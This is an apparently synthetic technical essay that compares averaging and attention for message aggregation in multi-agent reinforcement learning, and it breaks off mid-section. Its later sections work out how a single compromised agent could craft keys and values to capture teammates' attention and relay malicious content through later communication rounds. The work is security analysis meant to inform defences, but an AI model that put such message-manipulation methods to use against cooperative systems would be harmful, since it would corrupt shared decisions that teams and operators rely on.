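# Attention-weighted communication in multi-agent teams and the influence of one malicious sender

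## How learning agents weigh the messages of their teammates

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Agents in a cooperative team share one reward, a number they receive after every time step that depends on all their actions. This is difficult because each agent observes only part of the environment. A simulated car may detect only the cells around it, and a robot in a house has only the view from its own camera. The usual formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions and possible observations for each of N agents, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward function R. Each agent has a policy, which turns its observations so far into a probability for each available action, and training adjusts the policies to increase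 the expected sum of rewards.

Messages let the agents pool what they observe. In the family of designs that began with CommNet, a message is a continuous vector, a list of real numbers whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. The vector enters the receiver's network through differentiable operations, so during training the error signal passes back from the receiver's action to the network that produced the message, and the agents learn a usable code. The receiver's network has an input of fixed size, but the number of messages varies with the team, so some component has to merge them. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) describes this component as a separate module, the message encoder, which turns all the arriving vectors into one communication input. Averaging and attention are two ways to do this.

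### Averaging in CommNet

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet for teams in which every agent receives the full team reward. Each of J agents keeps a hidden state h, an internal vector that encodes its observation. At every communication step, agent j takes in the mean of the other agents' hidden states and updates its own:

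$$c_j = \frac{h_1 + \dots + h_J - h_j}{J-1}, \qquad h_j \leftarrow f(h_j,\, c_j)$$

Here c is the incoming communication, f is a neural network module whose parameters all agents share, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old hidden state. After the last step, an output layer turns the hidden state into action probabilities. The order of the agents does not matter, and agents may join or leave while the system runs.

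Even this crude channel helps a good deal. In one game, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 must each pull a different one of five levers, and each agent's only input is its own identity number. Without communication, the agents pulled 59% of the levers on average. With CommNet, they pulled 94% after reinforcement learning. A second task, the traffic junction, has become a standard test. Cars enter a grid on preset routes and can only advance or brake, and a run fails if any two collide. With the best of the three network types that Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried, CommNet cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%.

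CommNet leaves out the receiver's own message, so it divides by J−1. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that includes it and divides by N. Each of the N messages then has the fixed weight 1/N, which makes this version the most direct comparison with attention. Even with equal weights, a sender's influence depends on how large a vector it sends. In the traffic junction, most of the communication vectors that Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded were close to zero, so most cars added almost nothing to the mean and a few added a lot.

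Attention was introduced in response to an objection about relevance. In *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Jiang and Lu (2018) argued that an agent in a large team cannot pick out the useful information from everything the agents share, and that communication may then even hurt learning.

### Attention in TarMAC

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, replaced the fixed weights with weights that depend on both ends of each link. Every agent runs a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. At each time step the network takes in the agent's observation and the messages from the previous step, and produces an action and a new message. The message of agent i has two parts,

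$$m_i = [\,k_i,\; v_i\,], \qquad k_i \in \mathbb{R}^{16},\quad v_i \in \mathbb{R}^{32}$$

The value v carries the content. The key k, which the TarMAC paper calls a signature, only determines how much weight the content gets. An agent broadcasts the same 48 numbers to everyone.

On the receiving side, agent j computes a query q from its own hidden state, also 16 numbers long. It compares the query with each incoming key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides by the square root of the key's length so that longer keys do not inflate the result:

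$$s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad d_k = 16$$

This is the score. The softmax function then turns the N scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one, and the receiver adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jl})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ji}\,v_i$$

The receiver's policy takes the aggregated message c as input. The agents learn what to put into keys and queries from the task reward alone. The sender therefore helps set its own weight. Das and colleagues present this as the point of the design, since it lets a sender address a message to whichever agent needs it.

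In the paper's example, four agents in a grid world of coloured shapes must find red, red, green and blue. When agent 2 passes a blue shape, agent 4, whose goal is blue, begins to put its weight on agent 2's messages, and some steps later agent 4 reaches the shape. According to the paper, agent 2's key likely encodes the colour it observes, agent 4's query the colour it needs, and agent 2's value a location. The caution is justified because the evidence is the pattern of weights and movements.

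As a small worked example, suppose a team has three honest agents, A, B and C, with C as the receiver. Keys have four components instead of 16, so the divisor is 2, and each value is a single number. (Shrinking the value from 64 numbers to one only slightly reduced TarMAC's performance on the hard traffic junction, so this simplification is less artificial than it may seem.) C's query is (2, 2, 0, 0).

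| Sender | Key | Query · key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 6 |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 3 |
| C itself | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

The aggregated message is 0.665 × 6 + 0.245 × 3 + 0.090 × 0, or about 4.73, whereas a plain average would be 3. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a message that scores one point higher than another gets e (about 2.72) times its weight. Changing one score also changes every weight, because the weights must sum to 1. If A's key changes to (1, 0, 0, 0), A's score drops to 1 and its weight to 0.422, while C's weight on its own message rises from 0.090 to 0.155 even though that message is unchanged. No weight is ever exactly zero, however poor the match.

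The softmax includes the receiver's own message. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially when an agent has already reached its goal and only needs to stay there. Such an agent can put most of its weight on its own message while other agents use what it broadcasts.

TarMAC can also run several rounds of communication within one time step. After the first round the receiver mixes the aggregated message into its hidden state,

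$$h'_j = \tanh\big(W\,[\,c_j \,\Vert\, h_j\,]\big)$$

where W is a learned matrix and the double bar joins the two vectors end to end. From the new hidden state the agent computes a fresh key, value and query, and the exchange repeats. By the second round, then, every message already depends on what its sender received in the first.

All agents in these experiments use the same parameters, so they behave differently only because their observations and histories differ. During training, a critic network with access to every agent's hidden state estimates how good the joint action was. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using its own observations and the messages it receives.

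### Gates that open or close a link

Several well-known designs are described as attention, or compared with TarMAC, but determine influence in other ways. In ATOC, the system of Jiang and Lu, the attention unit is a classifier. Every T time steps (15 in the experiments), it takes an agent's internal encoding of its observation and intended action and outputs the probability that communication would help. If the output favours communication, the agent forms a group with a limited number of agents in its field of view, giving priority to those not yet in a group and, among these, to the nearest. A bidirectional recurrent network then combines the members' vectors. ATOC has no keys or queries, and the vector an agent sends does not affect who joins a group, although an agent can always start one.

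IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) presented in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, keeps CommNet's averaging and puts a binary gate in front of each sender:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}\,h_{j'}, \qquad g_{j'} \in \{0,1\}$$

C is a learned matrix. The divisor counts all active agents, so a closed gate does not raise anyone else's weight. Each agent has its own reward, so the model can be used where agents' interests conflict. In a pursuit game where the prey was trained along with the predators, the prey learned to keep its gate closed because open communication helped the predators find it. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the gate as a black box that learns from reward alone, with no explicit notion of uncertainty or disagreement between agents. More importantly for security, the gate lets an agent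 withhold its own messages but gives a receiver no way to block anyone else's.

In *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected that softmax leaves some weight on irrelevant agents, which reduces the weight on the few that matter. Their model, G2ANet, therefore weights teammates in two stages. A recurrent network reads the receiver's vector paired with each teammate's and outputs a gate of 0 or 1 for each link, then a query and key set soft weights on the remaining links. Read literally, however, the formula also includes the cut links in the softmax, with an exponent of zero. Since exp 0 is 1, each cut link still receives a share of the weight. Multiplying by the gate then discards that share, so the remaining weights sum to less than one. G2ANet's agents also send a single vector, which serves as the content and from which the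 receiver derives the key, whereas a sender in TarMAC can choose the key and content separately.

Vijay and colleagues had the same problem combining softmax with gates. They tried a variant of TarMAC in which a sigmoid function gives each message a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights no longer have to add up to a fixed total.

### What attention gains when every sender is honest

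Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, writes that TarMAC's mechanism consistently leads to better coordination than standard message passing. The measurements are less uniform than that. In the original experiments Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with a version that averages the messages, or on the traffic junction with CommNet. These are their success rates in per cent, with one round of communication on the traffic junction:

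| Task | No communication | Averaging | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 30 × 30 grid, all four agents seek red | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 99.7 ± 0.8 | 99.8 ± 0.9 |
| Shapes, 50 × 50 grid, all four seek red | 83.6 ± 3.3 | 89.5 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 1.7 |
| Shapes, 50 × 50 grid, goals red, red, green, blue | 69.1 ± 4.6 | 82.4 ± 2.1 | 85.8 ± 2.5 |
| Traffic junction, hard version, up to 20 cars | 74.1 ± 3.9 | 78.9 ± 3.4 | 84.6 ± 3.2 |
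| 3D house, four agents seek the fireplace | 62.1 ± 5.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |

Attention does not improve performance on the shapes task when all agents have the same goal. It helps when their goals differ, as expected of a mechanism for sending different information to different receivers. But the margins are small, and if the ranges are standard errors over five training runs, like the paper's error bars, none of the three larger gaps reaches two standard errors of the difference. A second round of communication raised TarMAC's score on the hard junction from 84.6% to 97.1%, a larger gain than that from CommNet to single-round attention.

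In its most controlled comparison, the same paper replaces the averaging inside IC3Net with TarMAC's attention and changes nothing else. In a pursuit game, this reduced the average time to finish from 52.4 steps to 41.7 with ten predators, but by well under one step with three or five.

Later comparisons by other groups do not establish that attention works better than averaging. In a ten-agent pursuit task without gates, Vijay and colleagues found that CommNet succeeded in 79 ± 7% of episodes and TarMAC in 81 ± 7%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, trained five architectures on the easy traffic junction. CommNet reached a success rate of 71.5%, TarMAC 79.4%, IC3Net 87.7% and G2ANet 96.1%. When they changed the training objective to reward compact messages that differ from agent to agent, CommNet overtook TarMAC, with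 99.8% against 97.6%. Das and colleagues had earlier measured 99.7% for CommNet and 99.9% for TarMAC on a junction with the same grid size, car limit and arrival rate. The 28-point gap between their CommNet result and Zhang and colleagues' first one suggests that the details of training matter more on this task than the choice between averaging and attention.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026), the most recent comparison, introduces D-GAT, a network in which agents exchange vectors only with neighbours, and information reaches the rest of the team by relay, one hop at a time. Shaik and colleagues compared attention with a plain mean in three StarCraft II battles, varying how many hops messages could travel. In the battle of six units against eight, which they chose as a very hard case, attention did better at every number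 of hops. In two battles with teams of ten, attention did better only at a single hop, and the mean did about as well once messages could travel half as many hops as there are agents. They conclude that in moderately complex scenarios one could drop attention to save computation. A designer worried about a hostile teammate could therefore use averaging with little loss of performance on some tasks, but would give up performance on others.

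### One malicious sender

In all these comparisons, every agent was an honest teammate, one that sends the messages its trained policy produces. Now suppose that after training, an adversary takes control of one agent's outgoing messages and leaves the other agents unchanged. That agent is a malicious sender. It still chooses its actions as before, so a compromised car brakes where it would have braked anyway. This restriction isolates the effect of the messages. If the car also drove badly, it could cause collisions without sending anything, and its effect on the reward would be a poor measure of how receivers weigh messages.

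A malicious sender controls only its own message, while an adversary who controls the network can rewrite or delete honest agents' messages, or deliver different versions of one message to different receivers. In TarMAC, a malicious sender broadcasts one key and one value to the whole team, and the honest agents' messages arrive intact. Message authentication detects tampering in transit but does not protect against a malicious team member with valid credentials.

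Attacks also differ in how much the adversary may change a message. For a sender under full control, the natural assumption is a free message, which can contain any numbers the format allows. A small perturbation, which must stay within a fixed distance of what the honest policy would have sent, fits an adversary who has to get past a check for unusual messages. This distance limit is the usual rule in research on adversarial images. Success with free messages is little evidence of what a small perturbation could do, and any comparison between attention and averaging must use the same limits for both.

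Finally, attacks differ in what the adversary knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the attacked model's parameters to compute how a change in the message will alter the receiver's attention weights and actions, while a black-box attack works without those parameters. TarMAC's agents all share the same parameters, so an adversary who can read the compromised agent's memory also has the network of every honest teammate. It doesn't have their current hidden states, which depend on observations it has not made, so it knows how each receiver computes its query but has to guess the query itself.

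## How one sender's key captures the attention of its teammates

In TarMAC, described by Das and colleagues, the sender and the receiver both influence how much the receiver listens to each message. The sender does this through the key it sends. In attention capture, a malicious sender uses a key that can obtain most of a receiver's attention weight, which leaves little for the honest messages.

In the earlier example with teammates A, B and C, C has the query (2, 2, 0, 0) and gives A's message a weight of 0.665 and B's a weight of 0.245. Suppose an adversary takes over B's messages and replaces B's key, (1, 0, 1, 0), with (2.16, 2.16, 0, 0). The new key points the same way as C's query and is a little more than twice as long as the old one. B's score rises from 1 to 4.32 and its weight to 0.90, while A's weight falls to 0.088 even though A's message hasn't changed. If B also changes its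 value from 3 to −6, the aggregated message falls from 4.73 to −4.87.

### The score needed for a given weight

Consider one receiver and N messages, one of them from the malicious sender, with score s. Assume for now that the other N−1 messages, including the receiver's own, all have a score of zero. Since exp 0 is 1, the softmax gives the malicious message the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \ln\frac{(N-1)\,w}{1-w} = \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

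These are the scores the sender needs:

| Weight sought | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 3.58 | 5.14 | 6.79 |
| 0.99 | 5.98 | 7.54 | 9.19 |

The score a sender needs to get a given attention weight grows only with the logarithm of the team size, N. For any given weight, a sender in a team of 100 needs a score just 3.21 points higher than in a team of five, although the team is twenty times as large. These figures are illustrative. They were calculated from the softmax formula, assuming the other senders' scores are zero, and were not measured on a trained team.

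In a trained team the honest messages would not all score zero. The general formula replaces N−1 with the sum of the exponentials of the other scores:

$$s = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + \ln\sum_{l \neq \text{mal}} e^{s_l}$$

If one honest message scores 5 and the rest score zero, the malicious sender needs a score of 7.22 to get 90% of the weight in a team of five, 7.31 in a team of 20 and 7.70 in a team of 100. The best honest score affects this requirement much more than team size does. The malicious sender must beat that score by at least ln 9, or about 2.20 points, whatever the team's size. Honest scores that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 have a smaller effect, raising the required score by about half a point in a large team.

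Despite the logarithm, attacks may do less damage as teams grow. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked agents that share learned features and observed that the malicious message had a weaker effect as the number of benign agents increased. But their message had to be indistinguishable from an honest one, whereas the formula above puts no limit on the sender's score. If a limit fixes the score at s, the sender's weight falls roughly as 1/N once N is large compared with exp s.

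### From score to key length

A sender chooses a key, and the score depends on how that key lies relative to the query. Writing |q| and |k| for the lengths of the two vectors and θ for the angle between them,

$$s = \frac{|q|\,|k|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Keys and queries in TarMAC have 16 components, so their dot product is divided by √16 = 4. If the query also has length 4, the score is |k| cos θ, where |k| is the key's length and θ is the angle between the key and the query. The shortest key that reaches a given score therefore points in the same direction as the query, and its length equals the score. To get 90% of the attention weight when the other scores are zero, a sender needs a key of length at least 3.58 in a team of 5, 5.14 in a team of 20 and 6.79 in a team of 100.

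If a key's 16 entries have mean zero and variance one, its ordinary length is about 4, because its squared length averages 16. The query length of 4 rests on the same assumption. On these assumptions, a malicious sender in a team of five needs only a key of ordinary length, so a check for unusually long keys would not detect it. The key must be about 1.3 times the ordinary length in a team of 20, and about 1.7 times in a team of 100.

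Training determines the real lengths, which could differ substantially from 4. Longer queries make capture easier, because if the query doubles in length, a key half as long gets the same score. A receiver needs large differences between scores to concentrate sharply on one teammate. Long queries can produce these differences, but they also raise the score of the best honest message.

A key at 45° to the query has to be 1.41 times as long as a perfectly aligned one to get the same score, and a key at 60° has to be twice as long. At 90° or more, lengthening the key doesn't raise the score. TarMAC's published equations don't limit the length of a key, and there is a precedent for unlimited messages in research on attacks on agents. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) leaves the size of the perturbation unbounded to test its models against a strong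 attacker.

### One broadcast key and many receivers

So far there has been one receiver. In a team of N agents there are M = N−1 honest receivers, each with its own query, and the malicious sender broadcasts the same key to all of them. Let u be a vector of length one and let the sender transmit the key tu, where t is its length. Receiver j then computes the score

$$s_j = \frac{t\,(u \cdot q_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

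If u has a positive dot product with every query, increasing t raises every score without limit, and the sender's weight approaches one at every receiver. If the dot product with some query is zero or negative, lengthening the key does not increase the sender's weight at that receiver. When the other messages score zero there, the malicious message's weight is at most 1/N, an equal share.

The vectors that have a positive dot product with a given vector u form an open half-space, the region strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. So scaling up a single key can capture the whole team's attention exactly when all the queries lie in one open half-space.

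In *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) list the standard result that such a u exists if and only if the convex hull of the vectors does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. One direction is easy to show. If u exists, its dot product with any weighted average of the queries is a weighted average of positive numbers, so that average cannot be the zero vector. Complete capture therefore fails only when the queries point in directions varied enough that some weighted average of them is zero.

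Queries that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, can never do this. For them the sender can do more than capture. The equations

$$q_j \cdot k = \sqrt{d_k}\; s_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, M$$

have a solution k for any scores the sender cares to choose, so one broadcast key can give it a high weight at one receiver and almost none at another. Independence is possible for at most 16 queries of 16 components. Most of the TarMAC experiments stay below that number: the shapes and house tasks have four agents, the easy traffic junction at most five cars and the largest pursuit game ten predators. The hard junction, with up to 20 cars and therefore 19 honest receivers, is the exception. Dependence alone does not protect a team either. Two cars in the same state compute the same query, which makes their queries dependent, but any key that captures one captures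 the other as well.

A suitable direction may still call for a very long key. In one of their proofs, Kabluchko and Tarasov use a quantity that measures this cost:

$$\varphi = \max_{|u|=1}\ \min_{j}\ u \cdot q_j, \qquad |k| = \frac{\sqrt{d_k}\; s}{\varphi}$$

Here φ is the smallest dot product between the best unit-length key and any receiver's query, and the second formula gives the key length needed to reach score s at every receiver. If the M queries have length 4 and are all at right angles, the best direction is equally close to all of them and φ is 4/√M. With four honest receivers, a key must have length 7.17 to get 90% of the weight at each one, twice the length needed for a single receiver. With sixteen, it must have length 19.9, about five times the ordinary length, which a simple check on key length would catch.

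### Random queries and Wendel's theorem

Nineteen queries in 16 dimensions cannot be linearly independent. Whether they still fit into a half-space depends on how they are spread, and for one kind of random spread a theorem of James Wendel from 1962 gives the exact probability. For M vectors with d components it is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{M-1}{i}$$

As *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) puts it in other terms, this is the probability of at most d−1 heads in M−1 tosses of a fair coin. For 19 queries, the half-space fails to exist only as often as 18 tosses produce 16 or more heads, which happens in 172 of 262,144 equally likely outcomes. The probability that one key can capture all 19 receivers is therefore about 0.9993. The same formula gives these values for larger teams with 16-component keys:

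| Honest receivers | 19 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that one key can capture all | 0.9993 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The chance is even at 32 receivers because, under Wendel's symmetry, the break-even point is always twice the number of components d, as *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) notes. According to *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023), the shift from near-certain existence to near-certain failure happens in a window around that ratio, and the window's width shrinks as one over the square root of d. With 16 components the window is still wide, so either outcome remains possible at 24 or 40 receivers.

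The theorem assumes that reversing the sign of any of the queries leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and that any 16 of them are linearly independent with probability one. The queries do not have to be statistically independent, as Kabluchko and Tarasov stress, which helps because teammates exchange messages and see parts of the same scene. The sign condition is much less plausible for a trained team. Every TarMAC agent computes its query with the same network from a state shaped by the same task, and training gives no reason to expect a query and its exact opposite to be equally common.

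### Queries that share a direction

We have no measurements of query directions in TarMAC teams, but researchers have examined queries in language models, which use the same scaled dot product. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that queries and keys drift away in parallel directions during training. *Q-Filters* (Godey, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) examined individual attention heads in Llama models, which run many heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each head's queries had a clearly non-zero average along one direction, which was much the same for any text, and an average close to zero along every perpendicular direction. As a result, a key's average score is roughly proportional to its component along the shared direction.

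Language models develop keys that attract a wide range of queries even without an adversary. The first token of a text often becomes an attention sink, meaning that later tokens give it a large weight regardless of what it contains. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) measures the cosine between queries and keys in three models with eight billion parameters, and plots the first token's key separately from the rest.

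Even a modest shared component in the queries makes it much more likely that one key has a positive dot product with all of them, though it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each query has 16 independent, normally distributed entries with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the malicious sender uses a key whose entries are all equal and positive. The dot product of a query with the unit vector in that direction then has mean 4m and standard deviation 1. If m is zero, half of the queries have a negative dot product with the key on average. If m is 0.5, each query has a 97.7% chance of a positive dot product, and the probability that all 19 queries in a 20-agent team do is 0.65. If m is 1, the probability for all 99 queries in a 100-agent team is 0.997, compared with less than one in a trillion from Wendel's formula. The key is chosen without looking at any individual query, so a sender that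 knew the queries could do at least as well. However, the sender needs a longer key to capture the receivers whose queries align least with it. With m at 1 and 99 receivers, a key of length 6.79 gets 90% of the attention weight at a typical receiver, while the least favourable receiver would usually require a length of about 18.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated attention layer in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), before they turned to trained image models. Their inputs were random vectors whose entries each had mean μ. The layer multiplied them by a number w to get keys and by −w to get queries, so when μ was above zero, the queries clustered on one side of the origin and the keys on the other. The adversary could alter only one input, by at most ε per entry, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave the altered key at least 99% of their attention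 weight. The adversary needed a smaller ε when μ, the size of w or the number of dimensions increased.

A short calculation shows why. Subtracting ε from every entry of the input moves its key toward the cluster of queries and raises its score by, on average,

$$\Delta s = w^2\,\varepsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d_k}$$

All three quantities increase the effect of the same small change, while the score gain needed for capture grows only logarithmically with the number of keys. If the inputs are centred (μ = 0), the average gain is zero, so this simple shift cannot capture the queries as a group.

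This result applies only partly to teams. The queries in one head of a language model may well be more alike than those of agents with different jobs. Agents with different goals, which gained the most from attention on the shapes task, have reason to compute different queries.

### Opposed queries, length limits and several heads

Suppose training had given red-seeking and blue-seeking agents exactly opposite queries. A key that scores 3.58 with the red seekers then scores −3.58 with the blue seekers, and in a team of five it gets 90% of the weight from the former and 0.7% from the latter. Changing the key's length cannot make it capture both groups. A sender with no limit on key length can still capture at least half of the honest receivers, because for any direction not perpendicular to any of their queries, either that direction or its reverse has a positive dot product with at least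 half of the queries. The sender also transmits a new key at every time step, so it could capture the red seekers now and the blue seekers next. One key can capture both groups if their queries are only nearly opposite, but for two queries 170° apart, the best key is 85° from each and must be 11.5 times as long as a key aimed at just one of them to get the same score.

Limiting key length protects large teams better than small ones. If receivers shortened every key longer than 4 to length 4, a perfectly aligned key would score 4 against a query of length 4. With the other scores at zero, it would get 93% of the weight among five messages, 74% among 20 and 36% among 100. The protection also depends on the query. If the query has length 8, the same key scores 8 and gets 97% of the weight even among 100 messages. Shrinking the query and every key to length one would keep all scores between −¼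 and ¼, so no message would get more than 1.65 times the weight of another. But the receiver would then be almost unable to favour a useful message over a useless one, and attention would be little better than averaging.

A limit on the distance from the honest message restricts the sender more. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) lets an adversary move a message by at most a fixed distance, set to 1 in the experiments. The two communication methods it attacks do not use attention, so a limit of 1 has no special meaning for TarMAC, but it gives a sense of scale. Moving a key by a distance of 1 changes its score by at most 1 if the query has length 4. A message that started at a score of zero would go from 20% of the weight to 40% in a team of five, from 5% to 13% in a team of 20 and from 1% to 2.7% in a team of 100. The sender gains noticeable weight but does not capture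 attention in any of the three teams.

TarMAC's published equations compute one set of weights per receiver. A design with several heads computes several sets per receiver, one per head, each from its own query and key, and concatenates the aggregated messages. The sender then faces a separate half-space problem in each head, and each head has fewer components if the total key size stays the same. With 16 components split into four heads of four, Wendel's formula gives a 0.4% chance that one key can capture 19 receivers in a given head. A team of five, however, has four honest receivers, and four linearly independent queries in four dimensions always lie in a half-space.

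The result also depends on how much freedom the message format gives the sender. If the message contains a separate key for every head, the sender can design each one independently. In the usual transformer, learned matrices derive all the keys from a single vector. For complete capture, that vector has to satisfy one condition for every combination of receiver and head, 76 in the example above. This is harder, but an attack may not need complete capture, since the receiver's policy reads the joined output of the heads and one corrupted part may be enough to change an action. Lovisotto and colleagues, for example, optimised a single altered region of an image against many heads and layers at once and counted the attack as a success if the model's final answer was wrong.

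### What a compromised agent knows about its teammates' queries

Even with access to the shared network, the malicious sender has to guess the direction of its teammates' queries. It sends its key at time step t, but according to the paper's equations, the receiver computes its query from its hidden state at step t+1. By then the receiver has a new observation that did not exist when the sender sent its key.

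The sender can still make an informed guess about its teammates' queries. It can run copies of the shared network on the task in a simulator, record their queries and aim its key at the average. In language models, this kind of estimate needs few samples. Godey and colleagues used 3,000 per model, saw little improvement beyond about 1,000, and obtained very similar directions from different collections of text. The sender can also use its teammates' broadcasts. At every step, each honest teammate broadcasts 48 numbers that the shared network has computed from its 128-number hidden state. These numbers do not determine the state, but the sender could train a second network to predict the next query from them. How accurate such predictions would be on a TarMAC team is an open question.

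A sender that can use a long key needs only a rough guess of the query direction. If the guess is off by 60°, a key twice as long makes up for the error. Small errors also preserve the half-space condition, because a finite set of positive dot products stays positive when the queries shift slightly. Accuracy matters more when key length is limited. With keys and queries both of length 4, a 60° error reduces the sender's attention weight from 93% to 65% in a team of five, and from 74% to 28% in a team of 20.

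Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the adversary. Standen and colleagues assume full white-box access because they want to find the worst case. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) considers white-box attacks "too idealistic" and studies black-box attacks. For a team with shared parameters, the right assumption depends on how the adversary got in. The objection to white-box attacks is much weaker if the adversary has extracted a captured robot's software, because that software includes the query function the team shares. An adversary who controls only the robot's transmitter doesn't have that function.

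Multiplying the robot's honest key by a large number gains the second adversary attention only if that key already has a positive dot product with the queries. In language models, Godey and colleagues found that the keys point on average away from the queries in the vast majority of heads. The typical score is then negative, and a longer key receives less attention. In a team whose keys behaved this way, the adversary would have to reverse the key before lengthening it. Whether TarMAC keys do so is unknown, but an adversary without access to the parameters could try both signs and watch which of them changes the teammates' behaviour.

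### How later rounds pass captured content on

With several rounds of communication per time step, honest agents become carriers of the malicious content. With the learned matrix W split into the part that acts on the aggregated message and the part that acts on the old hidden state, TarMAC's update between rounds reads

$$h'_j = \tanh\big(W_c\, c_j + W_h\, h_j\big)$$

If the malicious sender's value has 90% of the weight in c at receiver j, j's second-round message will depend on that value. Other agents will receive the message as j's, with a key computed by an honest network. The malicious message may therefore influence a third agent through j, even if that agent gave it almost no weight in the first round.

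A malicious sender's influence can spread quickly through the teammates it captures. Suppose it captures ten of the 19 honest agents in a team of 20 during the first round. In the second round, one of the other nine gives all 20 messages equal weight, so it puts 5% of its weight on the malicious sender and 50% on the ten captured agents. The captured agents' messages also depend on their own states, so 55% is an upper limit on the share of the second-round input that the first-round attack can affect. The agent's opposed query protected it from direct capture, but it can still be influenced through the captured agents' messages.

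Capture in the first round can also make capture in the second easier. Captured receivers get nearly the same aggregated message, which tends to make their new hidden states, and so their new queries, more alike. A very large value would push every entry of the hyperbolic tangent to +1 or −1, with signs that depend only on W and the malicious value. All receivers would then have the same hidden state and compute the same query, so one key could easily capture them all. But a value that large would also dominate the hidden state under averaging, because it would still be very large after being divided by N. Capturing attention therefore matters to the relay when the value has to stay within an ordinary range.

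*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* warns that coordination breaks down quickly once malicious messages propagate through a team, and TarMAC's update rule gives them a path to do so. How much of the malicious content survives each step depends on the trained matrices. Das and colleagues saw no benefit from more than two rounds of communication on the traffic junction task, so a designer has little reason to add more. Using a single round would shorten the path but not remove it, because the aggregated message also updates the recurrent state from which an agent produces its next broadcast, and the malicious content reaches the rest of the team one time step later.

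## When attention gives one sender more influence than averaging

Attention capture matters because it changes the aggregated message. A sender's influence on a receiver is the largest change it can cause in that aggregate by swapping one permitted message for another, while every other message stays the same:

$$I = \max_{m,\,m'} \big|\,c(m) - c(m')\,\big|$$

The maximum is over all pairs of messages the sender may send. An adversary can push the aggregated message at most I away from its honest version, and its best attack always pushes it at least I/2 away.

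A rearrangement of the attention formula makes the comparison with averaging easy. The malicious sender's score does not affect the ratio between any two honest weights, so the honest messages always combine into the same vector h, the aggregate the receiver would have without that sender. If the malicious message has weight w and value v, then

$$c = h + w\,(v - h)$$

A sender's value sets the point toward which it pulls the aggregate, and its key sets how far. In the earlier example with teammates A, B and C, C's aggregate is 5.28 with only the messages from A and C. Adding B's honest message, with value 3 and weight 0.245, lowers it to 4.73. Adding B's malicious message instead, with value −6 and weight 0.90, lowers it to −4.87. Averaging follows the same formula, except that h is the plain mean of the honest values and w is always 1/N.

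### Values of any length

If a value can contain any numbers at all, both rules fail completely. To move the aggregated message to a target c*, the sender solves the formula for its value:

$$v = h + \frac{c^* - h}{w}$$

A solution exists whenever w is above zero. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves the corresponding result for distributed training, where a central server combines updates from many workers. No linear combination of the updates, including averaging, withstands even one Byzantine worker, which may send anything. Softmax gives every message a weight above zero, so attention has the same weakness.

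B's influence is then unlimited under both rules, which differ only in how large a value B must send. To push C's aggregated message to −100, B must send −306 under averaging. Under attention, it must send −425 with its honest key, which gets less than an equal share of the weight, or −112 with the capturing key. A check for very large values would catch all three. The choice between attention and averaging therefore matters only once receivers limit the length of a value.

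### Values with a maximum length

Suppose no value, honest or malicious, may be longer than B. Under averaging, the sender moves the aggregated message furthest by replacing a value of length B with its negative. The two values are 2B apart and each has weight 1/N, so the influence is 2B/N.

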